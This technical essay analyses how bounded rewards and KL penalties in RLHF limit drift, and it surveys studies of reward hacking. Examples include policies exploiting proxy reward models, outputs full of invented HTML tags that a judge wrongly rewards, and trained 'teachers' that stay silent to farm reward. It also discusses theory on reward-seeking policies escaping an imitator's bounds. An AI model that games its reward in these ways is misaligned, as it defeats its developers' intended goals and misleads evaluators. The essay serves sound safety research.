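Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The window runs from −1 to 1, so a response that scores 2 gets the same reward as one that scores 1. Once the policy has raised the running mean to 1, with the same spread, the window runs from 0 to 2, and the response that scores 2 gets 1 point more. The score above which the reward stops increasing therefore rises with the running mean. The cap exp(R/β) applies to the optimum for one fixed reward, so it doesn't limit the total drift of a run whose reward keeps changing.

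The min-max window moves too, but a new record score only widens it, which shrinks the gaps between all the other scores. Min-max and standardization both just shift and rescale the rewards, so each is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient. The effective coefficient is β times the range of scores for min-max and β times their standard deviation for standardization. If scores are roughly normal, 33,000 of them span about eight standard deviations, so min-max would penalize drift about eight times as strongly as standardization. This could explain much of the difference between win rates of 67% and 0.03%, and a developer could have obtained the same penalty by raising β.

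Where the reward levels off also matters. A sigmoid of the uncentered score has the same range of 1 as the centered sigmoid, and therefore the same cap, but Fu and colleagues found that it did substantially worse. Centering improved tanh, another S-shaped function, too. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which gave low win rates early in training and reward hacking later. Its slope implies an effective KL coefficient of about 2,700β at the reference level and 1.3β three points above it, so the penalty was strongest at the start and almost back to its ordinary level for responses with very high scores.

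Those very high scores were the least reliable. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted win probabilities with the judge's verdicts and found that the two agreed well only up to a prediction of about 0.8, which corresponds to a centered reward of 1.4. The effective coefficient of the centered sigmoid is 6β at that reward and 22β at a centered reward of 3, so this transform penalizes drift most where the reward model is least reliable.

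### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues compared the raw reward and the centered sigmoid again on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. They used PPO, GRPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also has a critic. The table shows win rates against the reference policy.

| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declines, sigmoid keeps improving | Raw falls to 0.40, sigmoid near 0.74 | Both stable |
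| Gemma2-9B | Raw falls to 0, sigmoid stable | Raw falls to 0, sigmoid avoids collapse | Mild late hacking with both |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapses, sigmoid above 0.6 | Both stable | Raw falls from 0.68 to 0.52, sigmoid ends near 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve | Both stable, little improvement | Raw 0.84, sigmoid 0.81 |

Bounding the reward with a sigmoid helped in most runs where the raw reward caused problems and made little difference elsewhere. With Qwen3-4B-Base under GRPO, the raw reward did slightly better. DPO, which has no reward model to exploit, also performed well, reaching about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, well above both GRPO runs.

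Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of responses from the Gemma2-2B run with PPO and the sigmoid. They preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, while the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred it in 68.5%. This supports the automatic judge's verdicts, but the sample included no responses from the raw-reward runs, where those verdicts matter just as much.

### Comparing policies with the same KL divergence

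A larger KL coefficient β also reduces total drift. To test whether a bound does more than that, an experiment has to compare policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Fu and colleagues report proxy reward and win rate but not KL divergence, so their results don't show whether bounding the reward helps beyond reducing drift.

Exact optimization of the raw reward gives the highest average proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. If a transformed reward still produces better answers at that KL divergence, the improvement must come from which responses gain probability, and on which prompts.

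Wang and colleagues had already made this comparison in 2024 for the centered log-sigmoid, the transform they derived from the goal of sampling good responses. They trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, for 20,000 PPO steps at a range of KL coefficients. They trained their 220-million-parameter reward models on half of Anthropic's helpfulness or harmlessness data and used the other half to train the policy. To judge the policy's responses, they used a larger reward model trained on the same preference dataset and a medium-sized PaLM-2 model that they asked which response was better.

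Both judges preferred policies trained on the transformed reward more often than those trained without the transform, at every level of KL divergence. The transform restricts drift by itself, so the researchers had to lower the KL coefficient β to reach the same divergence. For helpfulness, the smallest β in their sweep was about 0.020 with the transform and 0.088 without it.

At about the same KL divergence, the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores, which may explain the improvement. It also made two shortcuts less common. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward kept telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional.

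The evidence from the first judge is weaker than it looks because its measure suits the transform. A helpful answer counted as a win only if it beat the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. The transform uses the same percentile, computed with its own reward model, as its reference value, and gives little reward for improvement above it. But Wang and colleagues report consistent results for other percentiles, and the PaLM-2 judge instead compared each answer with a random one from the reference policy.

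They also tested the two parts of the transform separately on helpfulness:

- Centering alone didn't change the results, as the theory predicts.
- The log-sigmoid alone, with a reference value of 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward.

A reference value of 0 is arbitrary because preference data don't determine the level of the reward. Fu and colleagues' result for the uncentered sigmoid fits this explanation.

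When Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness, adding the transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards for both PPO and best-of-n. Tighter drift limits can't explain the best-of-n result, because the drift limit of best-of-n is n whatever the reward. But this gain comes from how the transform combines two rewards, so it is little evidence about the effect of bounding a single one.

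### Independent tests

In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used the centered sigmoid as a baseline for their own method. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, and another language model scored the resulting conversations from 0 to 1. The sigmoid raised the score from 0.835 to 0.849 for the smaller model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the larger one.

These gains may be noise. The same researchers ran both methods on math problems with a 0/1 reward. With only two reward values, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the sigmoid almost exactly, so the two methods should perform the same. Average accuracy with the sigmoid was 0.5 points lower for the smaller model and 0.2 points higher for the larger one. These differences give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

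The conversation experiment has a similar problem. The smaller model's average proxy reward rose only from 0.051 to 0.084 during ordinary GRPO training. A sigmoid is nearly linear over such small differences, and GRPO also cancels linear rescaling of the reward. The experiment therefore hardly tests the sigmoid, unless individual scores vary much more than these averages or Zhou and colleagues rescaled them first.

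In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use rewards to adjust a model's next-token probabilities as it writes, without changing its weights. They find that, at a fixed β, the reward between 0 and B that serves the user best gives B to responses the user values above a threshold and 0 to the others. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy achieves. In practice, they smooth the threshold into a sigmoid and estimate its position from ten sampled responses.

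They compared this with capping the reward at B, using Qwen3-8B and two guided decoding methods. Controlled decoding trains a network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, and ARGS applies reward scores directly to candidate tokens. The figures are average rewards.

| Reward | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Capped at B | 2.96 | 3.29 |
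| Sigmoid at the estimated threshold | 3.37 | 3.40 |

The researchers say that capping reduces reward hacking but also removes the distinction between excellent and acceptable answers. Losing that distinction would explain why capping cancelled nearly all of the gain from controlled decoding. Average reward can't reveal hacking, however, because it comes from the same reward model that guided the decoding. GPT-4 is a better check. Across six combinations of model, dataset and decoding method, it rated answers produced with the sigmoid reward at least as good as those produced with the raw reward in 59% to 75% of comparisons. These percentages include ties, so 50% would not mean equal quality.

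*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains the reward model alongside the policy, found that bounding the reward made no clear difference. It tested five clipping ranges, with widths from 2 to 20, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K was between 52% and 58% across these ranges, with no consistent trend, and was 58% without clipping. One possible reason is that the reward model was updated three times for every policy update, which gave the policy less time to exploit any particular mistake in the reward.

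### Why does a bound help?

#### Less drift

The simplest explanation is that a bound works like a stronger KL penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a large reward model as the true standard of quality, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, and optimized policies against the proxies. At a given KL divergence, the large model's score was the same whichever KL coefficient they used. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so the penalty had little effect beyond stopping the policy early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

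Fu and colleagues' results are largely consistent with this. A higher KL coefficient and a lower ceiling both improved the final win rate. Min-max did well although it only rescales the reward, and the centered sigmoid barely improved the best checkpoint. With their KL coefficient of 0.005, the sigmoid's effective coefficient is 0.02 at the reference level and 0.11 three points above it, close to the range of 0.01 to 0.1 over which raising the coefficient helped.

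There are also ways to prevent reward hacking other than limiting drift. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, argue that penalties on a model's outputs, such as the KL penalty, restrict useful changes along with harmful ones. They instead penalize changes in a quantity computed from the activations of the model's last layer. On helpfulness prompts with Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred responses from their method in 59% of comparisons and responses from PPO with a KL penalty in 11%.

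#### Drift in better places

A curved transform also changes where the policy drifts. With the log-sigmoid, more of the policy's KL divergence comes from prompts it answers badly, and less comes from pursuing scores that may be wrong.

Wang and colleagues' matched comparison is the best evidence for this explanation, because a difference in total drift can't explain its result. It doesn't show that boundedness is responsible, since the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. The result also seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that the centered sigmoid hardly raises peak quality. If drift in better places improves quality at every KL divergence, it should also improve the best checkpoint. The two projects used different transforms, models and judges, so their results may not actually conflict, but no experiment has settled this.

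#### An easier job for the critic

Fu and colleagues favor an explanation in which very large rewards make the returns vary more, so the critic has more trouble predicting them. The critic's errors then distort the advantages and cause overly aggressive updates. As evidence, they show that the critic's loss was more stable with the sigmoid and that the sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic.

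The way some runs failed may be the strongest support. With Gemma2-2B and A2C, the proxy reward first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is reward hacking. The proxy reward then dropped to about 1.7. A policy that exploits the reward model would keep its high score, so this drop looks like a breakdown in training.

The other evidence is less convincing. The critic's loss is a squared error, so dividing all rewards by ten makes it a hundred times smaller even if the predictions are no better in relative terms. Fu and colleagues also prove that if every per-token reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million. Bounding a single final reward between 0 and 1 already limits its variance to 0.25, so the theorem adds little.

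GRPO doesn't isolate the critic's role either. It divides by the standard deviation, which cancels most of the extra KL penalty that the sigmoid would otherwise create, so the sigmoid should have a smaller effect under GRPO even if the critic is irrelevant. GRPO also has no critic to stabilize, yet on Llama3.1-8B the raw reward still led to hacking and the sigmoid reduced the damage.

Two experiments would separate these explanations. The first would run PPO on the raw reward, with β tuned so that the policy drifts as far as it does with the sigmoid. If quality is then equal, less drift is enough to explain the sigmoid's benefit. The second would run GRPO, which has no critic, and skip the division by the standard deviation to keep the sigmoid's effect on the penalty.

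### Has anyone tested the cap itself?

None of these studies compared measured likelihood ratios with exp(R/β). Wang, Lin and colleagues come closest in theory by proving that the KL divergence is at most proportional to B/β, but their main results are for reward, diversity and coherence.

PPO already computes log(π/π_ref) for every sampled response, so recording the largest value would add almost no computation. A sample would miss rare responses, but any sampled ratio above the cap would mean the trained policy isn't the theoretical optimum.

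In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the centered sigmoid had a range of 1 and β was 0.005, so the likelihood ratio was capped at exp(200), a limit that would have been very easy to satisfy. The uncentered sigmoid had the same cap and did much worse. The centered sigmoid's success in these experiments therefore did not come from a tight limit on the likelihood ratio.

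## What loosens the cap in real training?

The cap exp(R/β) applies to the exact optimum of one objective, with a fixed reference policy, a positive KL coefficient and a single bounded reward for each response. Most training runs break at least one of these conditions. A weaker limit on average drift often still holds, but it barely restricts rare responses. Even where the cap holds, it limits harm only relative to what the reference model would do.

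### Before the policy converges

The reference policy pays no KL penalty, so its score on the objective is its average reward, r̄. Suppose a partly trained policy π scores at least as well:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ r̄.

Rearranging gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (E_π[r] − r̄)/β ≤ R/β.

This holds for any algorithm and any stopping point, and a developer can check the condition from the run's average reward and average KL divergence. Mroueh's limit on the gain, R·√(KL/2), also holds for every policy. Substituting it for the gain gives KL ≤ R²/(2β²), which is tighter when R/β is below 2. The bound for the exact optimum was R²/(8β²), so stopping early or overshooting can loosen the bound by a factor of four.

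The likelihood ratio of a single response has no such protection. Suppose R/β = 2 and the reference policy succeeds half the time. The optimal policy then beats the reference on the objective by 0.43β. A worse policy could give up that advantage by making one rare response more common, even a response with the lowest reward. The cap limits the one-in-a-million behavior discussed earlier to about 7 in a million, but a policy that only matches the reference on the objective can show the behavior 3.9% of the time.

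A policy close to the optimum can still far exceed the cap. Korbak and colleagues describe KL-regularized training as variational inference, a search for the policy closest to π* among those the network can represent. As shown earlier, KL(π‖π*) is the shortfall on the objective divided by β. With a shortfall of only 0.01β, the probability of the same behavior can still reach about 0.2%, nearly 300 times what the cap allows. I wouldn't expect ordinary training to favor such policies, since the extra probability doesn't improve the objective. But the objective hardly penalizes them, so a bug or an accident of generalization could produce one without visibly changing the score.

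The bound also applies to the KL divergence averaged over prompts, not to each prompt separately. If 99 prompts each have the surplus of 0.43β from the example, the hundredth can drift by about 42 nats without pushing the total below the reference policy's score. With that much drift, the policy can always give a response that the reference policy gives with probability 10⁻¹⁸.

### Resetting the reference policy

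Some developers replace the reference policy with the current policy from time to time and continue training. If every round converges, each one multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β).

The policy after k rounds is the optimal policy for a single round with coefficient β/k, so the cap against the original model is exp(kR/β). With R/β = 2, the cap is a factor of 7.4 after one round and 22,026 after five.

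The KL divergence on the dashboard returns to zero at each reset, so it doesn't measure the accumulated drift. Adding up the values from all the rounds can underestimate that drift. Suppose one round raises the probability of a behavior from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the next raises it to 5%. The two divergences are 0.013 and 0.148 nats, which add up to 0.161, but the divergence from the original model is 0.84. Multiplying the likelihood-ratio limits for successive rounds does give a valid limit on the total change in likelihood ratio.

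The same multiplication applies when each round has a new reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, collecting new preference data and training new reward and cost models each time. If a pipeline like this uses each round's policy as the next round's reference, the total exponent is the sum of the three R/β values. Their objective also subtracts a harm score with a weight λ that changes during training, so the range of the combined reward changes too.

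#### Same optimum, different results

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether resetting the reference does anything beyond lowering β. Their main task was summarizing Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and a smaller one supplied the proxy reward. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and reset the reference every 200 steps.

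An ordinary run at β = 0.06 should have the same optimum as five converged rounds of resets at β = 0.3. For the smallest Pythia model, the two runs had similar proxy rewards around the point where they should coincide, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference did better than a fixed β but didn't match the resets.

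They attribute the difference to the training path. Resets keep the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a falling β only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. They also found that late in each round, after the reward had stopped rising, the gradient shrank and the reward model was more accurate on the policy's outputs.

The choice of KL penalty may be a simpler part of the explanation. The derivation assumes the ordinary KL penalty, but the experiments used the standard GRPO penalty in TRL, whose gradient is that of the reversed divergence. With that penalty, resets and a lower β no longer have the same optimum. For a question with a 0/1 reward and a reference success rate of 1%, two converged rounds at β = 0.3 give a success rate of 93%, while one round at β = 0.15 gives 85%. This weakens the claim that only the path differed, though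 it doesn't explain why the gold reward improved so much more than the proxy.

The advantage of resets also depended on the task. The table gives win rates against reference responses. The gold model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1-nano judged the answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
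| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

### Training without a KL penalty

As β approaches zero, exp(R/β) grows without limit, so a bounded reward no longer caps the likelihood ratio. According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent work with rule-based rewards has generally removed the KL penalty so that the policy can move further from its starting point. They cite the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. The Kimi team, however, kept the penalty for stability.

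With a 0/1 reward and a tiny β, the optimal policy is essentially the reference policy restricted to correct answers, so its KL divergence from the reference is about log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's success rate. But with β = 0, every policy that is always correct is optimal, including one that repeats a single solution word for word. If the reference policy gives that solution a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the KL divergence is 230 nats, even if the reference policy is already right half the time.

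The result then depends on the algorithm and on when training stops. Natural policy gradient is an idealized algorithm that measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change. If it can adjust every response separately, it passes through the policies π_s ∝ π_ref·exp(s·r) from the section on bounded rewards, where s is the amount of training so far. Stopping at s gives the same policy as converging with β = 1/s, so the cap, exp(sR), grows as training continues. Repeatedly training to convergence and resetting the reference to the resulting policy follows the same path, adding 1/β to s each round.

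Ordinary gradient ascent leaves this path. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Natural policy gradient preserves the 4:1 ratio between the correct answers, but ordinary gradient ascent on a separate score for each response raises the more common one's score faster. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, the ratio is about 30:1, and the rarer correct answer has fallen from 10% to 3.2%. The numbers would differ in a network with shared parameters, but the example illustrates how a policy can drift among equally rewarded responses when no penalty discourages it.

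Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with and without a penalty. In one version a program checked the answers, and in the other a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and graded the response. Both rewards were bounded, with at most 2 points for correctness and 3 for formatting. The table gives test accuracy, including for their own method, which penalizes large gradients and has no KL term.

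| Source of the reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program as judge, removing the KL penalty did no harm and helped the smaller model. With the language model as judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9%, even though the reward was bounded. The researchers saw outputs full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded.

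The KL penalty prevented the collapse even though the cap was useless. With a range of 5 and β = 0.05, an ordinary KL penalty would have a cap of exp(100). As in Fu and colleagues' runs, the protection must have come from the penalty's effect on training as a whole, which the worst-case cap doesn't describe. The researchers didn't tune β for these experiments, so the KL penalty might do better than the table shows.

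Training without a penalty also had a drawback when the checker was accurate. On MATH, a set of harder problems, accuracy on the most difficult fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000. Accuracy doesn't measure how far the policies moved, and we still lack evidence on the likelihood ratios of β = 0 policies.

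### Tokens and steps

A single bounded reward per response caps the likelihood ratio of the whole response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* notes that without discounting, penalizing the KL divergence at every token is equivalent to penalizing it over the full sequence, so the cap doesn't grow with response length. With R/β = 10 and 1,000 tokens, the average drift is at most 0.01 nats per token.

The drift allowed by the cap can be spread very unevenly across tokens. Let Z(h) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of a partial response h. Under π*, the likelihood ratio of the next token is Z after that token divided by Z before it. Both values lie between exp(r_min/β) and exp(r_max/β), so one token can use up the entire cap. If the first word decides whether an answer complies with a request or refuses, nearly all the drift may occur there. The ratios for later tokens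 then stay within what is left of the cap, because their product telescopes to exp(r/β)/Z.

Averaging the KL penalty over tokens can loosen the cap. If the code subtracts β times the mean KL divergence per token from a single final reward, the coefficient on the total KL divergence is β/T for a response of T tokens, and the cap becomes exp(TR/β).

Some methods miss the exact optimum but still obey the upper limit. *Q♯* (2025) proves that controlled decoding, which relies on predictions of the reference policy's final reward, can fail to maximize the KL-regularized objective. In its toy example, controlled decoding converges to a branch with lower reward as β shrinks. If the reference policy rarely takes that branch, controlled decoding also drifts further than the true optimum does. With exact reward predictions, however, its likelihood ratio to the reference policy never exceeds exp((r(y)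 − r̄)/β). By Jensen's inequality, each token's normalizing constant is at least exp(v/β), where v is the predicted reward before that token, so the product of the per-token bounds again telescopes. The lower limit can fail because a response may lose probability at many successive tokens.

#### Rewards at every step

If a policy earns a reward with range R at each of T steps, the total has a range of up to TR and the cap is exp(TR/β). With R/β = 0.5, one step allows a factor of 1.65 and twenty steps allow 22,026. (If the environment responds at random, even this can fail, as the section on bounded rewards explained.)

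A policy may also control how many rewards it collects. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. After each student reply, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how positive the reply sounded. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

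The researchers first tried a constant KL coefficient. Once the policy found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty became negligible. A coefficient large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

The trained teachers often said nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence produced steady reward. With 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more turns. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, silence was the natural continuation of the transcript and added very little.

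GPT-3.5-turbo rated the reference model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. Spread over 256 tokens, 20 nats is only 0.08 nats per token. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the budget, silence stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20, even though the drift per token had fallen. These results support their advice that developers watch the total KL divergence instead of the per-token figure.

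### What would a cap guarantee about harm?

Suppose each response y has a cost c(y) ≥ 0 that the reward ignores. If no response is more than m times as likely as under the reference policy, then

E_π[c] = Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ m·Σ π_ref(y)·c(y) = m·E_ref[c].

If a policy makes no response more than m times as likely as the reference policy does, its expected harm is at most m times the reference policy's. This limit is attractive for safety because it works without anyone knowing which responses are harmful. For the KL-optimal policy, m is exp(R/β).

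Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that sets m directly. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If the base distribution causes a million dollars of damage once in a million actions, its expected cost is one dollar per action, and the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten dollars.

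A policy trained with a reward of 1 for responses in the top fraction q and 0 for the rest approaches a quantilizer as β goes to zero. Best-of-n also approaches a quantilizer as n grows, if the reward is clipped at the threshold for that top fraction.

For a given limit on the likelihood ratio, a quantilizer also has the highest average reward, because it gives the best responses as much probability as the limit allows. In the three-response example with rewards clipped at 3, the KL-optimal policy has a largest ratio of 6.6 and an average reward of 1.61. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio returns C 6.6% of the time and B otherwise, for an average reward of 2.07. However, it never returns A, the reference policy's usual answer, and its KL divergence is 1.22, compared with 0.49 for the KL-optimal policy.

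#### Where the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the agent sees, and an implicit one, which it doesn't. The agent knows only that the implicit reward averages at least −k over human demonstrations. How well a quantilizer does in the worst case depends on what else is known about it:

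- If the implicit reward is never positive, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q of it on average, and no other strategy offers a better guarantee. If it can be as high as c, the possible loss grows by c·(1 − q)/q.
- If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation.
- If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

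Upper limits matter because large benefits can mask large harms in an average. The cap exp(R/β) limits how much likelier any response can become, which limits the harm from doing more of something bad. The loss from doing less of something good requires a separate limit. For example, if the usual responses contain a safety warning that the reward model ignores, shifting probability away from them loses the benefit of the warning, and capping how much likelier the other responses become doesn't make up for that loss.

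Carey tested quantilizers on two control tasks and a pinball game, all with deliberately flawed rewards. In all three, quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than agents that optimized the flawed reward. They did substantially better than plain imitation on one control task, but somewhat worse on the other and on pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey trained the networks to imitate the top demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

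Repetition also loosens the cap. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ten choices in a row by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, the same growth as with a reward at every step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to multi-step decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing such a policy, but a language model has far too many possible texts to list as the algorithm requires.

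### When the reference model is only an imitation

A limit relative to the reference model is reassuring only if the reference model is safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers trust the people whose behavior the model learned to predict, but the model only approximates those people. If they would never take some action but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, a cap of 10 allows the trained policy to take it about 1% of the time. That policy's likelihood ratio and KL divergence relative to the people are both infinite.

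Their main theorem describes an ideal imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of the data and favors those with short programs. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how the trusted people behave. Change it so that the behavior stays the same until some event E, and then switches to pursuing the reward.
2. If E has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well. The imitator can prefer the original only because its program is shorter.
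3. Let Δ be the number of extra bits the switch requires. The imitator must then give the switching behavior at least 2^−Δ of its total weight.
4. After E, a policy that pursues the reward is therefore never more than 2^Δ times as likely as under the imitator, however long it continues.

Here Δ includes a description of the reward and of the event, a constant for the search procedure, and a term for a number that the search uses. If Δ were 30, the imitator would give the reward-seeking behavior a probability of about one in a billion, and a cap with R/β = 21 would be enough to make that behavior more likely than not. The policy incurs the KL penalty for the switch only once, so a reward that accumulates over many steps can eventually outweigh the penalty at any fixed β.

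More training data doesn't change the bound. It only makes it harder to find simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that such policies exist within a modest KL budget, but real models are not ideal imitators. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the formalism is unrealistic and that their experiment tests only part of the argument. The silent teachers support the claim that a policy can redirect an imitator into simple behavior with little KL divergence, but not the claim that reward-seeking policies are simple, since silence is simple whether or not it earns much reward.

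The experiment offers weak evidence that Mixtral assigns too high a probability to silence. A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough for the policy to adopt a behavior that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps giving empty replies. If they are right, the policy was further from human behavior than from Mixtral, but they had no measurement of the human rate.

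A KL budget is a weaker safeguard here than a likelihood-ratio limit, as with the rare behaviors discussed earlier. A limit on total variation would be worse still. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit raises only the probability of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference policy imitates the trusted people perfectly.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. If the set contains the true model, the imitator never overestimates the probability that the people would take an action. A cap on the KL divergence or likelihood ratio relative to this imitator therefore also holds relative to the people themselves. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the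 remaining probability. These requests become rarer over time. The proposal is untested because nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a language model.
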